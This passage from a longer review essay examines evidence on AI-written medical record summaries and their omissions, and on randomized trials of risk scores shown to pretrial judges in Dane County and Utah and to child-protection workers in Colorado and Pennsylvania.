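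Later tools still leave things out. In a pilot with breast surgeons, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* found that GPT-4o's summaries were not thorough enough in 45% of cases and needed corrections in 40%. *OmitEHR* (2026), which tests a program for detecting omissions, reports that two clinicians independently confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. Clinicians who look for omissions will usually find one, and not every omission matters. In the Stanford pilot, physicians could spot the omissions on review, and none changed the patient's immediate care.

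The most alarming error in San Diego was a single wrong word about a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Kahl and colleagues write in their discussion that the summary had "severe" where the record had "moderate". But according to the physician's comment, which they also print, the heart specialist's note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The direction matters because overstating the disease could lead to unnecessary treatment, while understating it could delay a necessary operation.

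In either case, the mistake is visible in the summary. A doctor who doubts the word "severe" can look for the heart specialist's note, and a link would take them to it. If the summary had left out the valve disease, a doctor who read nothing else would have had no reason to look and no link to follow. The San Diego physicians could report omissions only because they had the notes to compare with the summaries.

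A little probability shows why silence is so hard to interpret. Suppose that a share *q* of patients have some important fact in their records, that a summary omits the fact with probability *m* when it is there, and that a summary never invents it. If the summary is silent, the chance that the fact is in the record anyway is

$$\frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1 - q)}$$

Suppose the chance that a patient's record contains a particular fact, *q*, is 10%. If the summariser misses the fact 5% of the time, a summary that doesn't mention it leaves about a 0.6% chance that it is in the record, and most doctors could reasonably move on. If the summariser misses it half the time, the chance is 5.3%, almost ten times as high. The two summaries can be identical, word for word, so the doctor needs to know the summariser's miss rate, *m*, and can't learn it by reading the summary more carefully.

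Medical knowledge helps doctors spot predictable gaps in a summary. A heart specialist will notice if a summary of heart failure omits how well the heart pumps. Doctors can fill some other gaps by asking the patient, whereas an official deciding an asylum claim from a transcript cannot question the claimant. Neither medical knowledge nor questioning helps much when the missing information is an unexpected fact about someone who is unconscious or confused.

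Citations may even make some readers less careful about the errors they can see. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested answers to medical questions rather than chart summaries. With AI help, its 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% against 34%) but much less likely to resist wrong advice (35% against 92%).

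### AI summaries against human ones

Without an AI summary, a doctor may only skim the file or rely on a colleague's summary, and people also leave things out when they summarize.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 against seven British family doctors. The doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. For each record, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not invented that record each wrote a summary of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors then rated both summaries with access to the full record.

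The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to omit important information but included more padding. Raters agreed that a summary had no unnecessary material in 91.9% of cases for the doctors and 40.5% for GPT-4. Accuracy was about equal, with the team's review of the comments finding 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries, one of which a rater called a hallucination, and 12 in the doctors'.

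The raters were not supposed to know who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. They were also co-authors of the study and had written the competing summaries, so they may have favoured the human style without meaning to.

The doctors also had more time than they would in a real clinic. They took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds just to read a record, and a standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes. GPT-4 took 16 seconds. The doctors' score of 7.39 therefore reflects preparation that few family doctors have time for. They would presumably have scored lower after a two-minute skim, although the study did not test this.

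Emergency departments offer a more realistic comparison, because physicians there routinely write a "one-liner", a single sentence that sums up the patient's history and reason for coming. They write it while being interrupted an average of 12 or 13 times an hour. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 real one-liners with ones GPT-4o wrote for the same patients from notes of their previous hospital stay. Emergency physicians rated both without knowing which was which. On average, they scored the AI's sentences higher out of 5 for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

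The reviewers' overall preferences were closer. They chose the AI's sentence in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%, and called the rest a tie. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI's sentence 56.8% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split.

Even this result probably overstates the AI's performance. Reviewers judged both sentences against the notes the AI had used, but the original physician had also spoken to the patient. Any detail the physician included from that conversation would look unsupported if it was missing from the notes. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimates as likely upper bounds. In early versions, the model also presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. Giving it three one-liners from similar patients reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

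Other comparisons favour human summaries. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, a study of 20 children with orthopaedic problems, gave human summaries an average score of 5.2 and the AI's 4.5, with some of the largest gaps in describing the accident and the order of events. In another study, of hospital inpatients, GPT-4 Turbo wrote more concisely than physicians but was less complete and made more errors. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparisons may well understate what current models can do. Together, they suggest that even those models did roughly as well as a competent colleague, with the result depending on the specialty and on how much time the colleague had.

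### Trials of care plans and finished work

Good ratings for a summary don't guarantee that its readers will make good decisions. In 2026, two randomized trials came closer to measuring those decisions by scoring what people produced after using a summary.

The first study, in Norway, comes closest to testing treatment decisions. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, randomly assigned physicians to three versions of a patient record. One group saw notes from a single source, such as a hospital. A second saw notes from several sources, and a third had those notes plus summaries, timelines and links to the originals. All three groups wrote a case summary and a care plan for the same three real patients, whose files were 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages long.

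In *Dignity Care*, a presentation of early results, Berntsen, Steinsbekk and colleagues (2025) scored physicians' answers against ideal answers written by a geriatrician and two family doctors. The team split the ideal answers into separate statements, and physicians earned one point for each statement they included, up to 67. Of the 93 physicians who enrolled, 90 provided data. Access to more notes added only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly three. Physicians with summaries and timelines scored 6.5 points higher than those with the same notes alone, and spent no more time.

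That fits the accounting experiments in which people used a smaller share of the information as the amount grew. The physicians had the extra notes but got little out of them until someone organized the material.

The trial has two important limits as evidence about AI. The summaries were mostly written in advance by a physician on the research team, so the trial shows what a good summary can do but not whether a model would write one. The summaries also drew on interviews with the patients about what mattered to them, which the other two groups apparently did not see. Since the task asked physicians to cover what mattered to the patients, some of the gain may have come from extra information rather than better presentation.

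The physicians with summaries still read some of the original notes. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) analysed the computer logs of the 29 people in that group. On average they spent 24 minutes on each patient, opened 8.3 notes for at least five seconds (range 0 to 25) and followed 2.9 links from the summaries. Eight notes are a tiny fraction of a file this size.

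The second trial did use AI. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested Scout at Duke University's health system. The tool searches a patient's record in response to a typed request and links every claim in its answer to a source. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. The tasks resembled their usual work, such as preparing a cancer patient's case for discussion by a panel of specialists. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which had involved Scout.

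With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Accuracy and relevance were about the same, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale, which is encouraging because the usual worry about summaries is that they leave things out. But Scout users were told to verify their work, and people in a trial may follow that instruction more faithfully than people at the end of a night shift. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout than when they worked from the record, though the evaluators did not. Gao and colleagues think that finding the information themselves may have given people more confidence in it.

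Neither trial tracked patient outcomes. A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, won't settle the question of treatment decisions either. Its main outcome is the physicians' own rating of their workload, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. The trial enrolled 284 outpatient physicians and began in February 2026, according to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*.

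A trial of AI advice in Kenya suggests why patient outcomes should be measured separately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) reports no short-term improvement in patient outcomes.

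### When summaries become part of the record

An AI summary that a doctor saves in the chart is one more document for the next doctor to read, or for the next AI to summarize. Summaries could therefore add to the overload they are meant to relieve.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, ran a simulation with 300 hospital records that predate AI-written notes. They added AI summaries of the earlier notes to each record, so that the summaries made up 5% to 50% of the text. Other language models then read the padded records and wrote an account of the patient's stay. For comparison, the team padded the same records with equal amounts of copied notes or boilerplate.

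The copied notes and boilerplate did little harm, but the AI summaries made the later accounts somewhat worse. When the summaries filled half the record, an AI judge rated the accuracy of the new accounts 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. The effect was modest, about half the ordinary variation between one attempt and the next, but the accounts became less similar to the clinicians' own in all seven models. Length can't have been the main cause, since the other padding was just as long. AI phrasing wasn't the cause either, because copied notes that a model had reworded did no more harm than the originals. The later model may have relied on the inserted summaries instead of the fuller notes, and so missed what the summaries left out.

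To test whether mistakes spread, the team also had a model add a tentative diagnosis that was unsupported by the record to an existing note. The diagnosis reappeared in the next model's summary in 24.6% of cases if it often accompanied the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it rarely did. The summaries nearly always still presented it as only a possibility. But a clinician who examined 14 realistic examples found that the diagnosis had carried over in seven, and judged that five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The usual automatic measures of summary quality barely detected the problem.

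All the readers in this experiment were language models, so it does not show how a doctor would cope with the same record. It also does not show that AI is making real records longer. The evidence on that is mixed, and most of it concerns "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with an ambient scribe were about 690 characters shorter, on an average length of roughly 10,000. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes one study with shorter notes and another in which physicians contributed more text with an AI scribe than with a human one.

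*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that AI-assisted notes in a network of emergency departments were much less likely to contain copied text. If AI drafts replace copied passages, the record could become shorter and easier to read. Saved chart summaries, however, lengthen the record because they restate notes that remain in the file. A doctor who finds a possible diagnosis in the latest summary may have to read several earlier ones to discover that nobody ever confirmed it.

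## Risk scores shown to judges before trial

American courts began condensing case files into numbers well before hospitals tried AI summaries. At the turn of the century, only twelve US jurisdictions had a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that eleven states and another 228 counties now use one. Researchers have tested these scores unusually directly by showing them to judges in a random half of real cases, withholding them in the rest, and tracking what happened to the people involved.

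Within days of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant, who is still legally innocent, will wait for trial in jail. The judge can release them on a promise to return to court, add conditions such as electronic monitoring, demand cash bail (money they must deposit to get out) or keep them in jail. The hearing usually takes two to five minutes.

### How a criminal history becomes three numbers

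Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. Each morning, court employees look up the people in the jail in several criminal records databases. They enter nine facts about each person into a program. One is age, and the others, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, come from the person's criminal record and current charge.

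The program gives each fact a whole-number weight and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6. One score rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, and the other rates the risk of an arrest for a new crime. A yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of violent crime. Together, the three results sort everyone who passes through the court into at most 72 groups.

The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but a second formula, the Decision Making Framework, varies from place to place. It combines the scores with local laws, policies and resources to recommend release or bail. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation, the nine facts and the events behind them. A judge who doubts a score can see which missed court dates raised it. Officials could not check the Home Office's asylum summaries in this way.

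The PSA uses neither race nor gender. It also leaves out whether a defendant has a job, family nearby or a long history in the area, because its designers wanted to avoid interviews, which are expensive and legally risky. It does not include the police account of what happened. In Dane County, the judge gets that account from a sworn police statement, and an assistant from the public defender's office tries to collect the personal details on a one-page form.

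Less obviously, a risk score also omits the effect of cash bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that the score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail. Among people with the same high score, some would stay out of trouble if they had to post cash, some would be arrested again whatever the judge did, and cash bail might make matters worse for others. A judge choosing between release and bail needs to know which group a defendant belongs to, which the score does not show.

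The file is short compared with that of an asylum claim, and the official in charge is limited mostly by time. A Dane County session hears 20 to 40 people in 90 to 150 minutes, at three to seven minutes each. The official has usually looked at the charges and the police statement beforehand. One judge told Esthappan that in other courts the reports arrive as the clerk is calling the case.

### How a score might change a judge's priorities

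Critics of these tools worry not only that scores may be wrong, but also that they make risk more salient to judges than other considerations. A release decision has to balance considerations such as public safety, the defendant's liberty, their chance to prepare a defense, and the harm that jail does to their job and family. A risk tool measures only how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge sees that likelihood as a number on a page that shows nothing about the other considerations.

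Research on framing suggests that people, including judges, try harder to avoid a loss when they are prompted to think about it. Seeing a risk score may therefore lead a judge to give risk more weight, even if the score is accurate and matches what she already believed.

This would not be overreliance, since the score may be right. The decision could still get worse, because the judge focused on one legitimate consideration and gave too little weight to others.

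Under Wisconsin law, once an official in Dane County decides to set bail, the amount may only be what is necessary to make sure the defendant comes back to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout nevertheless puts a score for the risk of new crime next to the score for the risk of missed court dates.

Supporters reply that the tools only improve judges' estimates of risk and leave judges free to weigh that risk as they like. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes two experiments with simulated sentencing decisions that seem to support the critics. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw a risk assessment. In the other, with 340 judges, a risk assessment made prison more likely for a poor defendant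 and less likely for a well-off one.

The result for judges is troubling because it suggests that the same kind of information can help one defendant and hurt another. One possible explanation is that a judge who might otherwise see poverty as a reason for leniency starts to see it as a cause of future crime. But neither experiment shows that participants gave risk more weight. They may instead have changed their minds about how risky each defendant was.

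### Testing the argument on members of the public

Green and Chen designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They recruited 2,140 Americans online and gave them short profiles of either criminal defendants or people applying for government home-improvement loans. Half saw a computer's estimate of the person's risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with no recommendation. Within each half, three-quarters decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the applicant, and the other quarter estimated the risk.

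They used separate groups because asking someone to estimate a risk makes them think about it. They took the average estimate from one group as the "perceived risk" for people in the other group who had seen the same information. If the computer's number affected only estimates, people who perceived the same risk should have made the same decisions whether or not they saw the number.

They did not. With *r* as perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the fitted model for defendants was

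$$\log\frac{P(\text{detain})}{1-P(\text{detain})}=\begin{cases}-2.74+0.60\,r & \text{without the score}\\-3.88+0.87\,r & \text{with the score}\end{cases}$$

Each additional ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when people did not see the score and by 2.39 when they did. Showing the score made people more lenient when perceived risk was below about 42% and harsher when it was above. With the score, detention was 6.3 percentage points less likely at a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely at 60%.

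Detention fell slightly overall, from 44.5% to 42.1%. In simulations that isolated the change in how people weighed risk, detention fell for both white and Black defendants, but it fell more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for Black defendants (3.0 points), which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. The same change helped people identify somewhat more accurately which defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Whether the change counts as harm depends on how much one values considerations other than risk.

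The loan results are easier to interpret as harm. The score lowered average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have reduced rejections. But the rejection rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it) because people who saw the score were about twice as likely to reject an applicant at a given perceived risk. Green and Chen estimate that the rejection rate would have been 14.9% if the score had affected only perceived risk.

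Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see it.

The defendant result may have a technical explanation unrelated to people's priorities. People who see the same risk score will probably make similar estimates, so the group average becomes a better guide to what each of them believes. Decisions would then appear to follow risk more closely even if everyone weighed it as before. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident. The loan result is harder to explain this way, since people rejected more applicants even at low levels of perceived risk.

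The participants were also not judges. They decided 30 cases in a row from seven facts about each person, with no lawyers, no police statement and no one's liberty at stake. A risk score is likely to stand out more in such a short profile than in a courtroom.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, ran a randomized trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners hold first hearings there and choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which works much like release on a promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner got the printout only for even-numbered cases.

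Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. When the commissioner did not see the printout, the decision differed from the PSA's recommendation slightly more than 30% of the time. With the printout, agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about four points, but the commissioner still rejected roughly a quarter of the recommendations.

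Decisions matched the recommendation about 75% of the time in cases with a printout, but they would have matched about 70% of the time without one, so the high agreement rate alone does not show that the court relied heavily on the score. The same problem affects a national survey that Esthappan cites, in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with a risk tool's recommendation.

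The printout did not make the court harsher or more lenient overall. In the earlier version of the data, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues used, 705 of the 948 cases with a printout resulted in signature bonds, as did 705 of the 943 without. But the printout did change who got them. It may also have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, though few of the defendants were women and the evidence is only suggestive.

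It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if someone gets a signature bond and is then arrested for a new crime, or has to post cash when they would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Unnecessary cash bail is the invisible error. But since the case numbers split people at random, the share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, and it has two parts:

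$$P(\text{would stay out}) = P(\text{signature bond, stayed out}) + P(\text{cash bail, would have stayed out})$$

In the earlier data, 53.1% of people in the printout group got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, compared with 52.4% in the other group. Researchers can't see how many people given cash bail would also have stayed out of trouble. But if the total who would do so is the same in both groups, unnecessary cash bail was about 0.7 points lower with the printout. The share who got a signature bond and were arrested again was 1.1 points lower, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Together, the error rate was less than two points lower with the printout, with a margin of error of roughly seven points by a simple calculation. Using slightly updated data and a more refined method, Ben-Michael and colleagues also find no significant change in accuracy. A large benefit looks unlikely, but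 a small benefit or a small harm could easily have gone undetected.

The final report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. Decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations overall, but the shift was substantial in some groups. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when there was none. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. The printout had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. The rate of new arrests, for instance, was 28% with the printout and 27% without.

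Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons why outcomes did not change. Defendants scored as high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than those scored as low risk, so the PSA may not have sorted Dane County's defendants very well. Cash bail may also have made little difference to behavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could hardly have changed the outcomes, so the lack of change is not evidence that commissioners ignored the printout.

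In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail decisions in the first year varied considerably less when commissioners had the printout. This may mean that commissioners treated similar people more alike, as supporters of risk scores hope, or that they paid less attention to what made each person different.

### What one court can show

The trial covers a single court, and officials elsewhere might trust the score more or less than officials there do. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge who decides with and without the PSA, while Greiner and colleagues refer to more than one commissioner. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges who respond differently to the score, and examines how such differences would affect the trial's estimates.

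The two groups of cases may also have influenced each other. A commissioner who has read hundreds of printouts may learn which records lead to high scores and apply this to cases without a printout. The measured effect would then be too small. The trial tested the effect of leaving out one printout in a court that uses them, rather than the effect of a court adopting them.

The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also received the printout, and if the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner normally granted one. Some of the score's influence may therefore have come through the lawyers. Prosecutors also complained that their own search of a defendant's record was sometimes less thorough than the one behind the PSA. The printout therefore probably gave the court new information about some defendants, and a commissioner who changed a decision after learning of a missed court date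 was not deferring to an algorithm.

A randomized trial in four Utah counties allows a rough comparison. Judges made the first decision online from written material alone, and nobody spoke for the defendant or the state. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. The Utah figures below are derived from the decisions that Imai, Shin and colleagues report for 9,855 cases.

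| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Short hearing with lawyers | Papers only |
| Cases analyzed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Agreement with the PSA when judges did not see it | About 70% | 42% |
| Agreement when they saw it | About 75% | 48% |
| Where they disagreed | PSA usually harsher | Judge usually harsher |

In Utah, the score changed judges' decisions by about six percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County, even though Utah judges had little else to go on. Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing without bail, Utah judges who had not seen the recommendation demanded cash in about 80% of cases, compared with 72% for those who had seen it.

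The difference in the last row of the table is surprising because the PSA calculates its scores the same way in both states. It must come from the local rules that turn scores into recommendations, the defendants, or how strict the judges already were. Because of those rules, a recommendation that looks like a scientific finding partly reflects county policy.

In Utah, following the score meant releasing more people. Judges released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18% when they did not. This counts against the fear that merely seeing a risk score makes judges harsher, and it fits Green and Chen's finding that a score makes people more lenient toward defendants they see as low-risk. Imai and colleagues do not say whether the change was an improvement overall, since their answer depends on the relative weight given to unnecessary bail and new crime.

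Some results outside these trials look better for risk scores. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies along with the tool, so the score may explain only part of the result.

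### When judges say they use the scores

The trials measure how much decisions change but not what judges are thinking. The best source on judges' thinking is Esthappan, who interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023 and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The courts used different risk tools, some of which also covered drug use, employment or family life.

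Lack of time was one reason judges relied on a score. One judge described running into court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the number, because "I don't have time to go through all the file." This is the clearest account from these courts of a summary replacing a case file. The same judge said that when he had time, he looked into what had caused a high score. Another paid attention only to very high and very low scores, since a middling one added little to what she would have assumed anyway.

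Judges discounted scores when they thought they knew something the tool did not account for. One judge routinely dismissed high scores that reflected old convictions, and gave the example of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. She also distrusted low scores for people arrested with certain guns. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, a public defender was citing his client's low score when she interrupted and ordered detention because the client had carried a high-capacity magazine.

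These overrides may well have been right, since the tool did not account for the weapon. But judges are not always good at knowing when to override. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the commissioner reject it in the right cases. Green and Chen note that in many places, when judges override a recommendation, they mostly do so to detain someone the tool would release.

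Politics helps explain this pattern. A judge who releases someone with a high score risks a front-page story if that person then hurts somebody, but jailing someone with a low score carries no such risk, because no one can show that the person would have behaved well. Some judges also used scores to deflect blame. One admitted to citing a low score to justify a release that the victim opposed. In such a case, the judge may have decided before seeing the score, which would then affect his explanation more than the decision itself.

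Judges' accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence, as Green and Chen's participants showed, but these accounts suggest that people find some numbers more persuasive than others. In Dane County, few of the judges who later reviewed bail looked at the PSA printouts. According to Greiner and colleagues, the one who did used the two main scores and the list of past events behind them. He was using the printout more as a guide to the person's record than as a substitute for it. He paid little attention to the recommendation, and he also gave little weight to the violence flag because he did not know how the county calculated it.

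The evidence from Dane County and Utah suggests that scores have not replaced judges' deliberation. Judges mostly decided as they would have without the PSA, which moved a net of perhaps one case in eighteen toward its recommendation. Many of these were probably close calls, like one that PBS Wisconsin reported from Dane County in 2018. A commissioner was unsure whether to require cash bail from a man who faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before. The PSA recommended a signature bond, and the commissioner agreed. The man came to court two months later but violated the bond that October.

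An average across all cases can still obscure whether judges read only the score when they are rushed. Dane County's court calendar offers a way to check, since sessions there were typically fuller on Tuesdays and after public holidays. If time pressure makes officials rely more on the score, the printout should have changed their decisions more on those days than on quieter ones.

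## Risk scores shown to child-protection workers

The risk scores that some American child-protection agencies use leave out what the caller has just reported, much as the Public Safety Assessment leaves out the police account of what a defendant did. Workers have to take the caller's report into account themselves, so these agencies offer a good test of whether a score leads workers to neglect the rest of a case file or frees them to think about it.

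American agencies receive about four million reports of alleged child abuse or neglect a year. For each report, or "referral", a screener or a small team decides, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. Agencies investigate about half of all referrals. A child may be hurt or killed if a referral is wrongly closed, and a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic visit. The case file consists of the caller's account and the agency's existing records on the family, which can run to hundreds of items.

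### What the score leaves out

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a typical tool, used by a large county in Colorado. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan fitted a statistical model to about 500,000 past records. The model uses several hundred facts, mostly about the family's earlier contact with child protection, to estimate the chance that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. It excludes race, ethnicity and disability. The tool then sorts children into bands and displays each child's band as a score from 1 to 20.

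The chance of foster care rises faster than the score. It is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, so even a child with the top score is slightly more likely than not to stay out of foster care. The model ranks a child who later entered foster care above one who did not about 76% of the time.

The score leaves out the current allegation partly because the text of new referrals never reaches the state servers that run the program. The county also chose to keep the tool narrow and have its workers assess the new report themselves, so nobody can safely follow the score alone. Under state law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

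The risk score leaves out information, but the Colorado county trained its workers to expect a score that covers only the past. The caseworker in the benefits office, by contrast, does not know that her summary omits the letter on page 140.

### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested the tool in a randomized trial from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new referrals. After someone read out the caller's account, one member, usually a supervisor, opened the tool. It displayed scores for a random selection of households and none for the others. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

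Children whose teams had the score made fewer of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. An index combining six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

The evidence for this benefit is good but not overwhelming. The margin of error for injuries just includes zero, and the one for the index just excludes it. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. On the other hand, all six moved in the same direction, and there was no improvement among children whose teams should have had a score but could not see it because the tool was temporarily down.

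Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and high-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated in either group. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent visit, so another investigation might have added little.

The teams instead got better at choosing among children with similar scores. Children whose referrals they closed later suffered less harm when the teams had the score than when they did not. Since the agency investigated neither set of children, the difference probably comes from which referrals the teams chose to close. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the teams had it, compared with 6% when the teams did not. The difference in later harm was largest among children who scored 20 and whose referrals were closed. Their later harm was almost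 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams lacked the score and about 0.1 above when they had it.

### Where the workers' attention went

These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the score had distracted workers from the allegation. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in teams' discussion notes. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could put more effort into judging the new report in light of that history.

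Consistent with this idea, almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals. The harm index was about 0.1 standard deviations lower with the score when the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, but the score made no difference when they didn't.

The word counts are weaker evidence. The list of time words includes words about both the present, such as "current", and the past, such as "previous", so the count would also rise if a team merely talked more about the family's history. The tool listed a score for each child, and note-takers usually copied the scores down, which could account for some of the extra mentions of siblings. The length of discussions did not change noticeably. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have helped, regardless of the score shown. Freed effort is a plausible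 explanation for the better choices, but the trial gives much stronger evidence that the choices improved than of why they improved.

The trial also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores and ignored its workers' judgment. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, children would have fared no better than they did with teams that had the score. Using the algorithm alone, the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than it did with the teams.

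The results on racial disparities look encouraging but are based on few children. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similarly low scores. When they could see it, the two rates were about the same. The sample included only 170 Black children, though, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but chance could explain the change.

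A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers some support. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that gaps between Black and white children in screening and removals narrowed with a similar tool there. Vaithianathan helped to develop that tool too, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

### The Northampton trial

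In Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, workers did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial there covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

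The results of the two trials are more compatible than they first appear. The Colorado trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in foster-care placements, so it does not contradict the increase in Northampton. The Northampton supervisors were also deciding which cases to examine more closely, and a score based on a family's past is more directly useful for that than for judging whether a new allegation meets the legal test.

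The fall in later reports is hard to interpret. Some of it could come from the foster placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report. Grimon and Mills also consider repeat reports a noisy measure of harm, since they depend on who happens to see the child.

A tool that predicts foster care also becomes harder to evaluate once it influences who enters foster care. If supervisors place more children in care because of high scores, the predictions will look more accurate even if the children were in no greater danger than before. Hospital records avoid this problem, which is one reason the Colorado results are useful.

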